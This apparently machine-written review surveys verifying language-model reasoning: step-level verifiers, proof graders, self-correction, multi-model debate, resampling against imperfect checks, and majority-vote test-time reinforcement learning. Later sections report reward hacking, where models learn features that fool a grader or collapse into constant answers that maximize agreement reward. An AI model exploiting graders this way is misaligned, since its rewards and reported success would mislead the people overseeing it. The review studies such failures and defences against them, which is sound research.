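Human labels are expensive, so later projects such as Math-Shepherd and OmegaPRM, both described in *PRO-Step* (2026), generated labels automatically. A program cuts a solution off after a given step, has a model finish it several times, and calculates the percentage of attempts that reach the known answer. *Multi-step Problem Solving Through a Verifier* (2024) trains a verifier to predict this percentage instead of the 0 or 1 that a human would assign.

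The last column of the table contains invented percentages of this sort. After step 2, most continuations would subtract 40 from 60 and answer 20, so the step gets a low score. After step 3, the right answer is already written down, so the score is perfect. The percentage measures how often continuations reach the right answer, not whether the step is valid. A valid step in a very hard problem may score badly because few continuations succeed.

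To rank whole solutions, a program has to combine the step scores. *Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (2025) multiplies them, which gives 0.9 · 0.2 · 1.0 = 0.18 here. Another option is to take the lowest score, 0.2. Multiplying penalizes long solutions, since twenty steps that each score 0.97 have a product of 0.54. Taking the lowest score avoids this, but it gives a solution with one doubtful step the same score as a solution with ten.

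### Finding the first wrong step

*ProcessBench* (2024) tests whether a model can find the earliest mistake in a solution or recognize that there is none. It ignores later steps because their correctness is often debatable, as with step 3 above. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the model's accuracy on flawed solutions and its accuracy on fully correct ones. A verifier that passed everything would get 100% on the correct solutions, 0% on the flawed ones and an F1 of 0.

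According to *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025), existing step-level verifiers tested on this benchmark did poorly on problems harder than those in GSM8K and MATH, and general models prompted to criticize each step did better. Automatic labels are part of the problem. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) reports a very low F1 for a verifier trained on such labels, and the best verifier in its comparison was trained much more directly on individual steps.

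Many newer verifiers write a critique before giving a score. GenPRM, a step-level verifier from 2025, explains its view of each step and then labels it. The solver can use the written critique, and a person can check it. But a correct label can come with a mistaken critique. In an example from *Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a model correctly identified which step of a solution to a handshake problem was wrong, but then changed the answer to 22 when it should have been 12. The researchers therefore gave credit only if the correction also led to a valid solution.

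### Grading whole proofs

A proof has no final number to compare with an answer key, so the grader has to judge the argument. In *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026), 48 experts spent more than 1,000 hours grading over 1,300 proofs that five models had written for university problems. The experts passed 67.7% of the proofs. Seven language models then graded the same proofs.

GPT-5.2 Pro, the strongest of these judges, accepted 38.0% of the proofs that the experts had rejected, and Llama 4 Maverick accepted 74.8%. The pass rates imply that 83% of the proofs GPT-5.2 Pro accepted were good. For Llama 4 Maverick the figure was 73%, only slightly higher than the 68% of all the proofs that were good.

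The experts took off marks for broken logic and missing assumptions, while the models often gave credit for a persuasive structure. One flawed proof assumed that a graph was finite so that the induction would end, although the problem allowed infinite graphs. Another assumed the correspondence it was supposed to prove. Two of the judges also gave slightly higher scores to proofs with more mathematical typesetting, but the correlations were below 0.2, so formatting explains little of the leniency.

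*AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models as graders on 888 proofs. Experts read each proof to the end instead of stopping at the first mistake, because a harmless slip in notation may come before a gap that ruins the argument. A second model then compared each grader's explanation with the experts' analysis, and the last column shows the results.

| Grader | Invalid proofs accepted | Valid proofs rejected | Invalid proofs rejected for the right reason |
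|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest setting) | 26.7% | 21.1% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 29.4% | 21.9% | 55.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51.0% | 6.0% | 39.1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 61.3% | 4.8% | 32.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 62.1% | 3.6% | 35.0% |

GPT-5.5 rejected 73.3% of the invalid proofs, but in about a quarter of those rejections its explanation did not match the flaw the experts had found. Its acceptance multiplies the odds that a proof is valid by 3.0, compared with 1.6 for Claude Opus 4.8. A rejection by Claude lowers the odds more, however, dividing them by about 10, compared with 3.5 for GPT-5.5.

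These error rates are probably higher than they would be on ordinary proofs, because Kong and colleagues dropped the obvious cases and kept mainly proofs on which a model's repeated verdicts disagreed.

GPT-5.5 rejected nearly all of these valid proofs because it was too strict, for example by objecting to a conventional omission. *LemmaBench* (2026) also finds that model judges reject research-level proofs for imprecisions that a mathematician would ignore. Prompting a grader to be harsher may therefore make it accept fewer invalid proofs but reject more valid ones.

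Breaking grading into smaller checks may reduce both missed flaws and false alarms. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) tested three simpler ways of grading with GPT-5.4 models, and all three repeatedly passed the same invalid proof. A system that tested each step under strict rules, and confirmed every suspected flaw before reporting it, found the flaws in all 10 invalid proofs and passed 8 of 11 valid ones. The sample is tiny, and a grader that missed a quarter of all flaws would still catch all 10 about one time in 18.

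### DeepSeekMath-V2

A grader rewarded only for giving the right score can give a flawed proof a low score and invent the reason. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by adding a second grader that checks the first one's criticisms.

The first grader reads a proof, lists its problems and gives it a score of 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (sound overall, with minor errors or omissions) or 0 (fatally flawed). Training rewarded it for scores close to those experts had given a set of proofs on the same scale. The second grader reads the proof and the first grader's critique, and judges whether the listed problems exist and justify the score. It learned this from experts' ratings of critiques.

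The researchers then multiplied the first grader's reward by the second grader's rating. The average rating rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the scores remained as accurate. Because the second grader's ratings were used both to train the first grader and to measure the result, the increase may overstate the improvement. Kong and colleagues provide some independent support. When they rewarded their own grader for its explanations as well as its verdicts, it rejected 72.1% of invalid proofs instead of 67.3%.

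The same model also learned to write proofs and assess them. Before this training, it tended to call its own proofs correct even when the separate grader easily found flaws. The new reward weighted the proof's score at 0.76 and the self-assessment at 0.24. A model that wrote a worthless proof earned 0.24 if it accurately explained what was wrong with it and nothing if it declared the proof perfect.

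For the hardest problems, the system started with 64 proofs and graded each one 64 times. It then rewrote the best proofs in response to the criticisms, for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if a proof passed all 64 gradings. Human experts then marked the results.

| Competition | Result |
|---|---|
| International Mathematical Olympiad 2025 | 5 of 6 problems solved |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6 solved, partial credit on another |
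| Putnam 2024 (for undergraduates) | 118 of 120 points; the best human score was 90 |

When the model didn't fully solve a problem, it usually identified the real faults in its proof. These results are excellent for a 2025 model, but they cover only 24 problems.

Requiring 64 passes works well against flaws that the grader notices only occasionally. If each grading has an independent 10% chance of catching a flaw, a flawed proof passes all 64 about once in 850 times. More gradings don't help if the grader never notices the flaw. Kong and colleagues tested a similar rule, requiring eight passes, on 94 proofs. Their trained grader accepted 23% of the invalid proofs when it graded each once, and requiring eight passes reduced this only to 15%. If the errors had been independent, the rate would have fallen to almost zero.

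### Asking a model to correct itself

Asking a model to review and revise its own answer takes fewer resources. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) found in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* that this often made answers worse.

| Model and test | First answer | After one review | After two |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school mathematics (GSM8K) | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, common-sense questions | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% |
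| GPT-4, school mathematics (GSM8K) | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, common-sense questions | 82.0% | 79.5% | 80.0% |

Earlier studies had reported large gains because their programs used the answer key to decide when to stop. If a program asks for a revision only when the answer is wrong, the model never gets a chance to change a right one, and even random guessing improves the result. Without the key, the models could not reliably judge which answers needed changing.

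More recent results are more favourable. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, tested five newer models and found that reviewing their own answers improved the models' average results on every benchmark. The table shows accuracy before and after the review for three of the models.

| Task | Claude Haiku 4.5 | DeepSeek V3.1 | Gemini Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
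| Satisfiability problems | 75.6% → 93.6% | 78.6% → 92.7% | 97.0% → 100% |
| Hard reasoning puzzles, open answers | 28.8% → 31.9% | 35.3% → 47.0% | 80.9% → 82.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, multiple choice | 11.0% → 13.5% | 13.5% → 20.0% | 34.2% → 35.4% |

The gains were largest on satisfiability problems, where a model can test its answer by substituting the values into the clauses. Answers to Humanity's Last Exam can't be tested this way. Gemini 2.5 Pro changed 10.6% of all its answers there from wrong to right, but it also changed 9.3% from right to wrong, which was more than a quarter of its originally correct answers. The study did not compare the review with a majority vote using the same amount of computation, so some of the gains may come from the extra computation.

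Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, tested 29 open models on three benchmarks. Revision lowered accuracy in 39 of 82 combinations of model and benchmark. Let a be the share of first answers that are right, r the share of wrong answers that the revision repairs, and h the share of right answers that it spoils. Accuracy then changes by

(1 − a) · r − a · h

A reasoning model from the DeepSeek-R1 family started at 79.5% accuracy on GSM8K. It corrected 48.1% of its wrong answers and changed 4.2% of its right answers to wrong ones, for a net gain of 6.5 percentage points. With the same two rates, a model that started at 95% would lose 1.6 points, and one that started at about 92% would break even.

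This helps explain why reviews do little to improve the strongest reasoning models' answers. These models leave few mistakes to repair, and Stav and colleagues suggest that they may already correct themselves while producing their first answer. Another reasoning model in Zhang's study, Phi-4-reasoning-plus, corrected 27 wrong answers and changed 31 correct answers to wrong ones, although a length limit had cut off about half of its first reasoning attempts.

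### Discussion between models

Several models can also read each other's answers and revise their own. Huang and colleagues tried this with three copies of GPT-3.5. Two rounds of discussion raised accuracy on GSM8K from 76.7% to 83.0%, but a majority vote over the same number of answers reached 88.2%.

Later studies have mostly confirmed that discussion does no better than simpler methods. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B scored 66.7% on a set of hard exam questions when each copy reviewed its answer alone, and 60.7% when the copies debated. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026), Hao, Wu and colleagues studied questions on which five copies of GPT-4o disagreed. The copies changed 37% of their answers even without seeing anyone else's, so changes during a debate are not necessarily caused by it. Sharing full reasoning made individual answers more accurate, but the majority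 answer was no better than after separate reviews, and the discussion used 57% more tokens.

Discussion with other models can lead a model to abandon a correct answer. In an example from Hu's *One Axis, No Brake*, Qwen2.5-7B correctly answered that an ice cube melts in a hand because heat moves from the hand to the ice. It switched to the reverse after seeing that three other models had all chosen it, though they had given no arguments. Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) found in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* that debate could lower accuracy even when the stronger models outnumbered the weaker ones.

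Models that grade reasoning can be persuaded to abandon a correct verdict. In *SLMJury* (2026), three copies of a small model debated whether solutions were right. When the copies disagreed at first, the others persuaded the correct one to change its verdict in 35% to 40% of cases.

Hu points out that a change is harmful exactly when the original answer was right, so a filter that blocks harmful changes and keeps useful ones has to determine whether the model was originally right. The best signals for this, such as stated confidence and internal activity, had an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.89 across six model families. Discussion can't supply the missing knowledge if most of the group shares the error. On one benchmark of common misconceptions, groups that started mostly right reached a correct consensus 71% to 100% of the time, compared with 0% to 32% for groups that started mostly wrong.

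### When checking is easier than solving

Using a model to grade reasoning makes the most sense when checking a solution is easier than finding one. This is true of satisfiable formulas, but much less true of questions such as when a battle took place, because a model without outside evidence needs the same fact to check an answer as to give one.

A reader can follow a proof without being able to invent it, but spotting a gap often takes the same skill as avoiding one. Kong and colleagues used the same 31 problems to test how well models write and grade proofs. Models that wrote better proofs rejected more invalid proofs, with a rank correlation of 0.78, but also tended to reject more valid ones. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier that worked without reference answers and rejected 49.0% of correct solutions to the hardest quarter of problems, compared with 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter.

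*Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) describes BrokenArXiv, a benchmark in which models are asked to prove statements that a recent paper has refuted. Any claimed proof must be wrong, so a grader can reject it without finding the mistake. This tests whether a model is honest about its failures, but the method can't be used to grade a proof of something new.

The hardest case for a grader is a misconception that it shares with the solver. Suppose a proof shows that the values of a sequence of continuous functions approach a limit at every point, and concludes that the limit is continuous too. The inference is invalid. The functions x, x², x³ and so on are continuous between 0 and 1, but their values approach 0 at every point below 1 and stay at 1 when x is 1, so the limit has a jump. The conclusion would follow if the functions approached their limit uniformly, that is, at a common pace everywhere.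 Gonzalez and colleagues cite confusion between these two conditions as an example of the gaps in otherwise plausible proofs.

If a grader makes the same mistake as the model it grades, a step-level verifier gives the faulty inference a high score, and a written critique calls it standard. A panel of other models may also miss the error, because many of the errors models make are correlated. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine judges were wrong on 51 items, when less than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent.

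The second grader in DeepSeekMath-V2 checks only the criticisms that the first grader makes, so it can reject an invented flaw but can't catch a real one that the first grader missed. In the last two rounds of training, the researchers replaced human labels with an automatic procedure that labelled a proof fully correct if no grading had found a genuine problem. They report that these labels agreed well with expert judgement, but a proof whose flaw was missed by every grading would still have entered the training data labelled as fully correct.

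## Training and selecting systems to pass a check

A check's error rates usually come from tests on answers that were not selected for passing it. But developers often use the check to select answers, by drawing them until one passes, or to train a model, by rewarding answers that pass. In both cases, wrong answers that pass can accumulate in the results, even if the check itself stays the same.

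### Drawing answers until one passes

Suppose a verifier has a false acceptance rate of 1%, and a model makes 100 wrong attempts at one problem. If the verifier's errors are independent, the chance that it accepts at least one attempt is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

If a verifier has a 1% chance of accepting any given wrong answer, and its errors on different answers are independent, it has a more than 99% chance of accepting at least one of 500 different wrong answers. If all 500 attempts give the same wrong answer and the verifier is deterministic, it accepts all of them or none, so the risk stays at 1%.

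More attempts also change which problems get an answer. Suppose that on 60 of 100 problems, half of a model's attempts succeed, and on the other 40, none do. The verifier accepts every right answer and 1% of wrong ones, and the program returns the first answer that passes.

| Attempts allowed per problem | Right answers returned | Wrong answers returned | Returned answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
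| 1 | 30.0 | 0.7 | 2% |
| 10 | 59.4 | 4.4 | 7% |
| 100 | 59.4 | 26.0 | 30% |

Going from 10 attempts to 100 adds almost no right answers and about 22 wrong ones. If a wrong answer does four times as much harm as a right one does good, 10 attempts are better than one, but 100 are worse than not using the model.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, made this argument and measured the effect on two sets of programming problems, HumanEval and MBPP. They accepted any solution that passed the benchmark's own tests, then ran a much larger set of tests on those solutions. One accepted solution was supposed to pick out the positive numbers in a list but also turned decimals into whole numbers. It passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers.

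Weaker models' accepted solutions failed the larger tests more often. Even with unlimited attempts, several models could not match GPT-4o's single-attempt accuracy, because their accepted solutions were right less often than GPT-4o's first attempts. When the penalty for a wrong solution was four times the reward for a right one, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models in the main comparison. The share of wrong solutions rose steeply with the number of attempts for Llama-3.1-70B but much more slowly for the Code Llama models, and the researchers could not explain the difference.

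A later audit deliberately searched for such errors. Gupta and Joshi cite its results for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of repairs to real software. An attacking program found a wrong repair that passed the tests for 18.4% of the sampled tasks in a single attempt, and for 28.5% when it could make more attempts.

### Rewarding the majority answer

Training repeats this kind of selection many times. In reinforcement learning, a model generates several answers to a question, a program gives each a reward, and training makes the answers with above-average rewards more likely. The program usually compares the answers with an answer key. If there is no key, it can reward the answers that agree with the majority.

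Suppose a model gives one wrong answer 45% of the time, the right answer 40% of the time and other answers 15% of the time. In a large enough vote, that wrong answer wins. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) shows that a full round of training that rewards the majority answer would multiply that answer's odds by e^(1/β), where β sets how strongly training holds the model to its previous behaviour. If this factor is 2, the probabilities change as follows.

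| Rounds of training | Wrong majority answer | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45% | 40% |
| 1 | 62% | 28% |
| 2 | 77% | 17% |
| 3 | 87% | 10% |
| 5 | 96% | 3% |

A real training step moves the model only part of the way. He and colleagues prove that the model still approaches certainty in its initial majority answer if that answer stays the majority and every step makes it more likely. If the right answer had started at 45%, the same process would have made the model almost always right.

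When the two answers are this close, chance can influence which one takes over. With 64 samples, the right answer would win nearly a third of the first votes.

### Gains from test-time reinforcement learning

*TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used the majority reward for *test-time reinforcement learning* (TTRL), which trains a model on the same questions it has to answer, without the answer key. For each question, it took the majority vote of 64 samples and trained the model on 32 of them. The table shows accuracy before and after this training.

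| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9% → 40.2% | 46.7% → 83.4% | 29.1% → 27.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.6% → 10.0% | 48.6% → 63.7% | 30.8% → 34.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.9% → 46.7% | 82.3% → 89.3% | 48.1% → 53.0% |

After training, single answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B were even more accurate on average than majority votes by the original model.

These gains are surprising because only 37% of the model's first majority answers on AIME 2024 were right. But 92% of the individual rewards were correct. The most common answer made up only 16.6% of the samples, so most wrong samples disagreed with it and correctly received no reward. The 92% figure is only partly reassuring, because when the majority answer is wrong, every rewarded sample is wrong and any right ones receive nothing.

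Part of the Qwen model's improvement may have little to do with voting. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. In another study, given 60% of the text of each MATH-500 problem, the model could reconstruct 54.6% of the problems, so they were probably in its earlier training data. Llama-3.1-8B could reconstruct only 3.8%, which makes its gains under TTRL harder to explain by earlier exposure to the problems.

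### When agreement rises and accuracy falls

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with the same kind of reward on larger collections. On a set of 17,398 mathematics problems, the model's accuracy on separate tests at first rose about as fast as it did when trained with correct labels. Accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, just as agreement between the samples jumped. The collapsed model wrote nearly random text and ended almost every response with the same answer, whatever the question. This earns the highest possible reward because the samples agree with each other.

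Gupta and Joshi cite another run in which the accuracy of the sampled answers fell from 44.0% to 2.4% while the reward kept rising. He et al. tried five rewards based on a model's agreement with itself or its confidence, and accuracy rose and then fell with all of them. Even the most stable settings led to collapse after about 1,000 steps. The symptoms depended on the reward. For example, rewarding the probability of the whole text produced very short answers, and rewarding low uncertainty about each token produced repetition.

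Training on a small set of questions is safer than training on a large one. When Shafayat and colleagues trained on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, the model settled on one answer to nearly every problem and its accuracy stayed high. Once all the samples for a problem agree, they get the same reward, leaving no differences for training to reinforce. In a large set, there are always more problems on which the samples still disagree, so training continues. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) adds that the model becomes certain about each problem more slowly when there are more problems, while a tendency shared by all the problems, such as a favourite answer, grows at the same rate however many there are.

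A rise in average accuracy can hide losses on individual problems. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) tracked each problem separately for three models. The models became less accurate on 21.6% of the problems and learned to solve only 0.7% that they could not solve before. Most of the average gain came from problems they could already solve some of the time. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on MATH-500, average accuracy rose from 43.9% to 52.1%, although the model got worse on 53.8% of the problems. The much stronger Qwen3-4B got worse on only 0.8%.

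### Keeping minority answers alive

Some methods are designed to keep the right answer among the samples, so that the model or a later check can still find it. One adds a bonus for rare answers. If seven of eight samples agree, the majority reward gives 1 to each of the seven and 0 to the eighth. A bonus of −c · ln(share of the samples with this answer) adds c · ln(8/7) to each of the seven and c · ln 8 to the eighth. The eighth then has the higher total reward if c · ln 7 is greater than 1, which requires c to be above about 0.51.

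Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, derived this threshold and tested it on 128 problems, chosen so that the model's initial majority answer was wrong on half of them. Their count excludes problems where the model's samples almost always agreed from the start. After 200 steps without a bonus, at least 95% of the samples gave the same answer on 66% to 79% of the remaining problems, compared with at most 2% of them with a bonus of c = 0.6.

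With the bonus, the model produced at least one right answer in 32 samples on 71.0% of problems, compared with 56.1% without it. But the bonus lowered the accuracy of single answers from 48.1% to 36.5%. When a step-level verifier chose among the 32 samples, accuracy was 56.9% with the bonus and 52.6% without it. The untrained model reached 60.3% with the same verifier, so training lowered accuracy in this setup with or without the bonus.

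Hwang and Hwang also prove, for a simplified model of training on one problem, that a bonus that treats all answers alike never changes their order. Such a bonus can keep a right answer from disappearing but can't move it ahead of a wrong answer that is in the majority.

Other methods change the source of the vote. Shafayat and colleagues took all the majority answers from the original model before training began, which kept training stable and gave about the same accuracy as updating the votes. *Co-rewarding* (2025) takes the reward from a second version of the question, or from a source separate from the model being trained. Both approaches stop the model from raising its reward just by agreeing with itself more, but a misconception in the original model can still produce a wrong majority answer.

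### Graders as a source of reward

A grader's mistakes affect training in a similar way. If the grader accepts a share t of right answers and a share f of wrong ones, the average reward is t for a right answer and f for a wrong one, so training favours right answers when t − f is positive. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) found in *Rate or Fate?*, both in theory and in programming experiments, that random errors mostly slow learning when t − f is positive, but that wrong answers come to dominate when it is negative.

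By this measure, even mediocre graders look usable. On MATH-500, the difference is 0.50 for the language model that accepted a third of wrong answers and 0.90 for the rule-based checker that accepted none. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment that reversed the rewards on 40% of questions, which leaves a difference of only 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards, but Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% were reversed.

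Real graders' errors are rarely random, though. The table shows four results from Gupta and Joshi's survey.

| Error in the reward | Effect of training |
|---|---|
| A rule-based checker rejected some right answers. | Final score of 51.8, compared with 54.5 after repairing the errors |
| Weak tests accepted some wrong programs, but the model did not learn to exploit them. | Reward was inflated by 8.4 points; accuracy on new problems hardly changed |
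| A step-level verifier graded whole solutions. | Accuracy on GSM8K fell from 71.1% to 31.2% |
| In an artificial test, the checker accepted every answer that contained a certain word. | Accuracy of 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a correct checker |

Gupta and Joshi conclude that how often a grader errs matters less than whether the model can learn to cause the error. Suppose a grader rejects every wrong answer except those with some feature, such as a certain turn of phrase. If 1% of the model's wrong answers have the feature, the false acceptance rate is 1%. If training raises that share to 90%, the false acceptance rate rises to 90% too. In the artificial test, a word that secured acceptance only half the time did not become more common, because it brought the model too little extra reward.

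False rejections do less damage than false acceptances because they withhold reward from right answers without rewarding wrong ones. A model can often avoid them by learning the answer format that the checker recognizes. Rule-based checkers tend to reject right answers, while model graders more often accept wrong ones, though both have exceptions.

Developers can retrain a grader on the wrong answers it accepted. In one set of ten runs that Gupta and Joshi describe, this reduced the average number of false acceptances during training from 655 to 42. But a fresh search found new inputs that the retrained graders wrongly accepted between 9% and 31% of the time.

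### Withholding a check

A check that plays no part in selection or training can reveal errors that the other checks missed. Stroebl and colleagues found such errors by scoring accepted solutions with larger test sets. If they had used the same tests to accept and score solutions, every accepted solution would have counted as correct.

In *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, Bodla and Yang (2026) applied the idea to Lean proofs of Putnam competition problems. They compared independent attempts with a search that favoured proof plans whose proofs had compiled. They examined the axioms behind each successful proof only afterwards. Some proofs by DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, the model affected by the tactic bug, relied on the axiom that stands in for a missing proof.

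| Attempts per problem | Proofs removed, independent attempts | Proofs removed, guided search |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 4 | 11 |
| 128 | 8 | 19 |

Bodla and Yang do not attribute these numbers to the search method, which may simply have produced more proofs of every kind. The results do show that bad proofs accumulated as attempts increased, and that a final check that took little compute was enough to remove them.

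A withheld check loses value each time someone uses its result to choose what to keep. Suppose the check passes a faulty system 5% of the time, and a team changes the system and tries again after every failure. If the system stays faulty and the results are independent, it has a 64% chance of passing at least once in 20 tries.

Using a fully reliable check at only some training steps is less effective. In an artificial test in Gupta and Joshi's survey, using it at every tenth step reduced a lasting halt in learning to a delay, but it had to be used at every second step to prevent a complete collapse. Even then, the model kept producing the feature that fooled the ordinary checker.

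### Combining verifiers that fail in different ways

If two verifiers each accept 1% of wrong answers and their errors are independent, only 0.01% of wrong answers pass both. The chance that at least one of 100 wrong attempts is accepted falls from 63% with one verifier to 1% with both. If the second verifier accepts half of the wrong answers that the first one accepts, the chance is still 39%, because repeated attempts can produce errors that both verifiers miss.

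Two language models may therefore be a poor pair for checking answers. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found that different models often gave the same wrong answer. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which better ways of combining judges' votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost because the judges' errors overlapped.

A misconception can win a majority vote, but it should be hard to prove in Lean unless the formal statement is also wrong. One study in the survey used a majority answer for training only if Lean accepted a proof of it. For one of the three models, average accuracy on nine benchmarks was 35.40%, almost the same as the 35.56% from training on correct labels. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also uses an outside tool to check the votes, so that a popular wrong answer does not automatically become the label.

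### Deciding when to stop

A simple stopping rule for repeated attempts is to set a low limit on their number in advance and return no answer if none passes. The right limit depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do.

During training, a small set of problems with known answers can show when accuracy starts to fall. Shafayat and colleagues set aside about 170 problems, 1% of their large collection, for this purpose. Accuracy peaked at nearly the same step on this set as on the other tests, so stopping there preserved most of the gain. Agreement between samples can't replace the labelled set, because it keeps rising during a collapse.

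Lin and colleagues look for a warning that needs no labels by tracking how often a problem's majority answer changes from one step to the next. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on MATH-500, the right answer made up 41.1% of the samples while the majority was still changing often, and 3.3% once the majority had settled. Their method reduces rewards while the majority is unstable, gives small rewards to common minority answers, and often skips training on problems where a contested answer has become dominant.

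This reduced the share of problems on which the Llama model got worse from 60.2% to 28.0%, and raised its average accuracy from 24.1% to 29.2% compared with ordinary TTRL. But a majority that settles may still be wrong, and there is little sign of the error if it was wrong and stable from the beginning.

### Having people audit a random sample

The defences reviewed by Gupta and Joshi include no direct test of having people audit randomly chosen answers, so the case for such audits is mainly statistical. If 1% of accepted answers were wrong, a random sample of 300 would contain no errors only about 5% of the time. Finding none is therefore good evidence that the error rate is below 1%, provided that the auditors can recognize errors.

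The audit sample has to come from the answers that were accepted after all selection and training. An audit of answers sampled before selection would miss the effect of selection, and an audit of only the answers the verifiers disagree on would miss errors they all accept. Auditing can also take a lot of expert time. The experts who graded university-level proofs for Gonzalez and colleagues took about 45 minutes per proof. At that rate, 300 proofs would take about 225 hours.

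Random sampling is a suitable way to estimate an error rate, but it may be a poor way to choose which answers to correct during training. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, correct labels for 20% of the problems prevented collapse when the researchers targeted particular problems, but not when they picked them at random.
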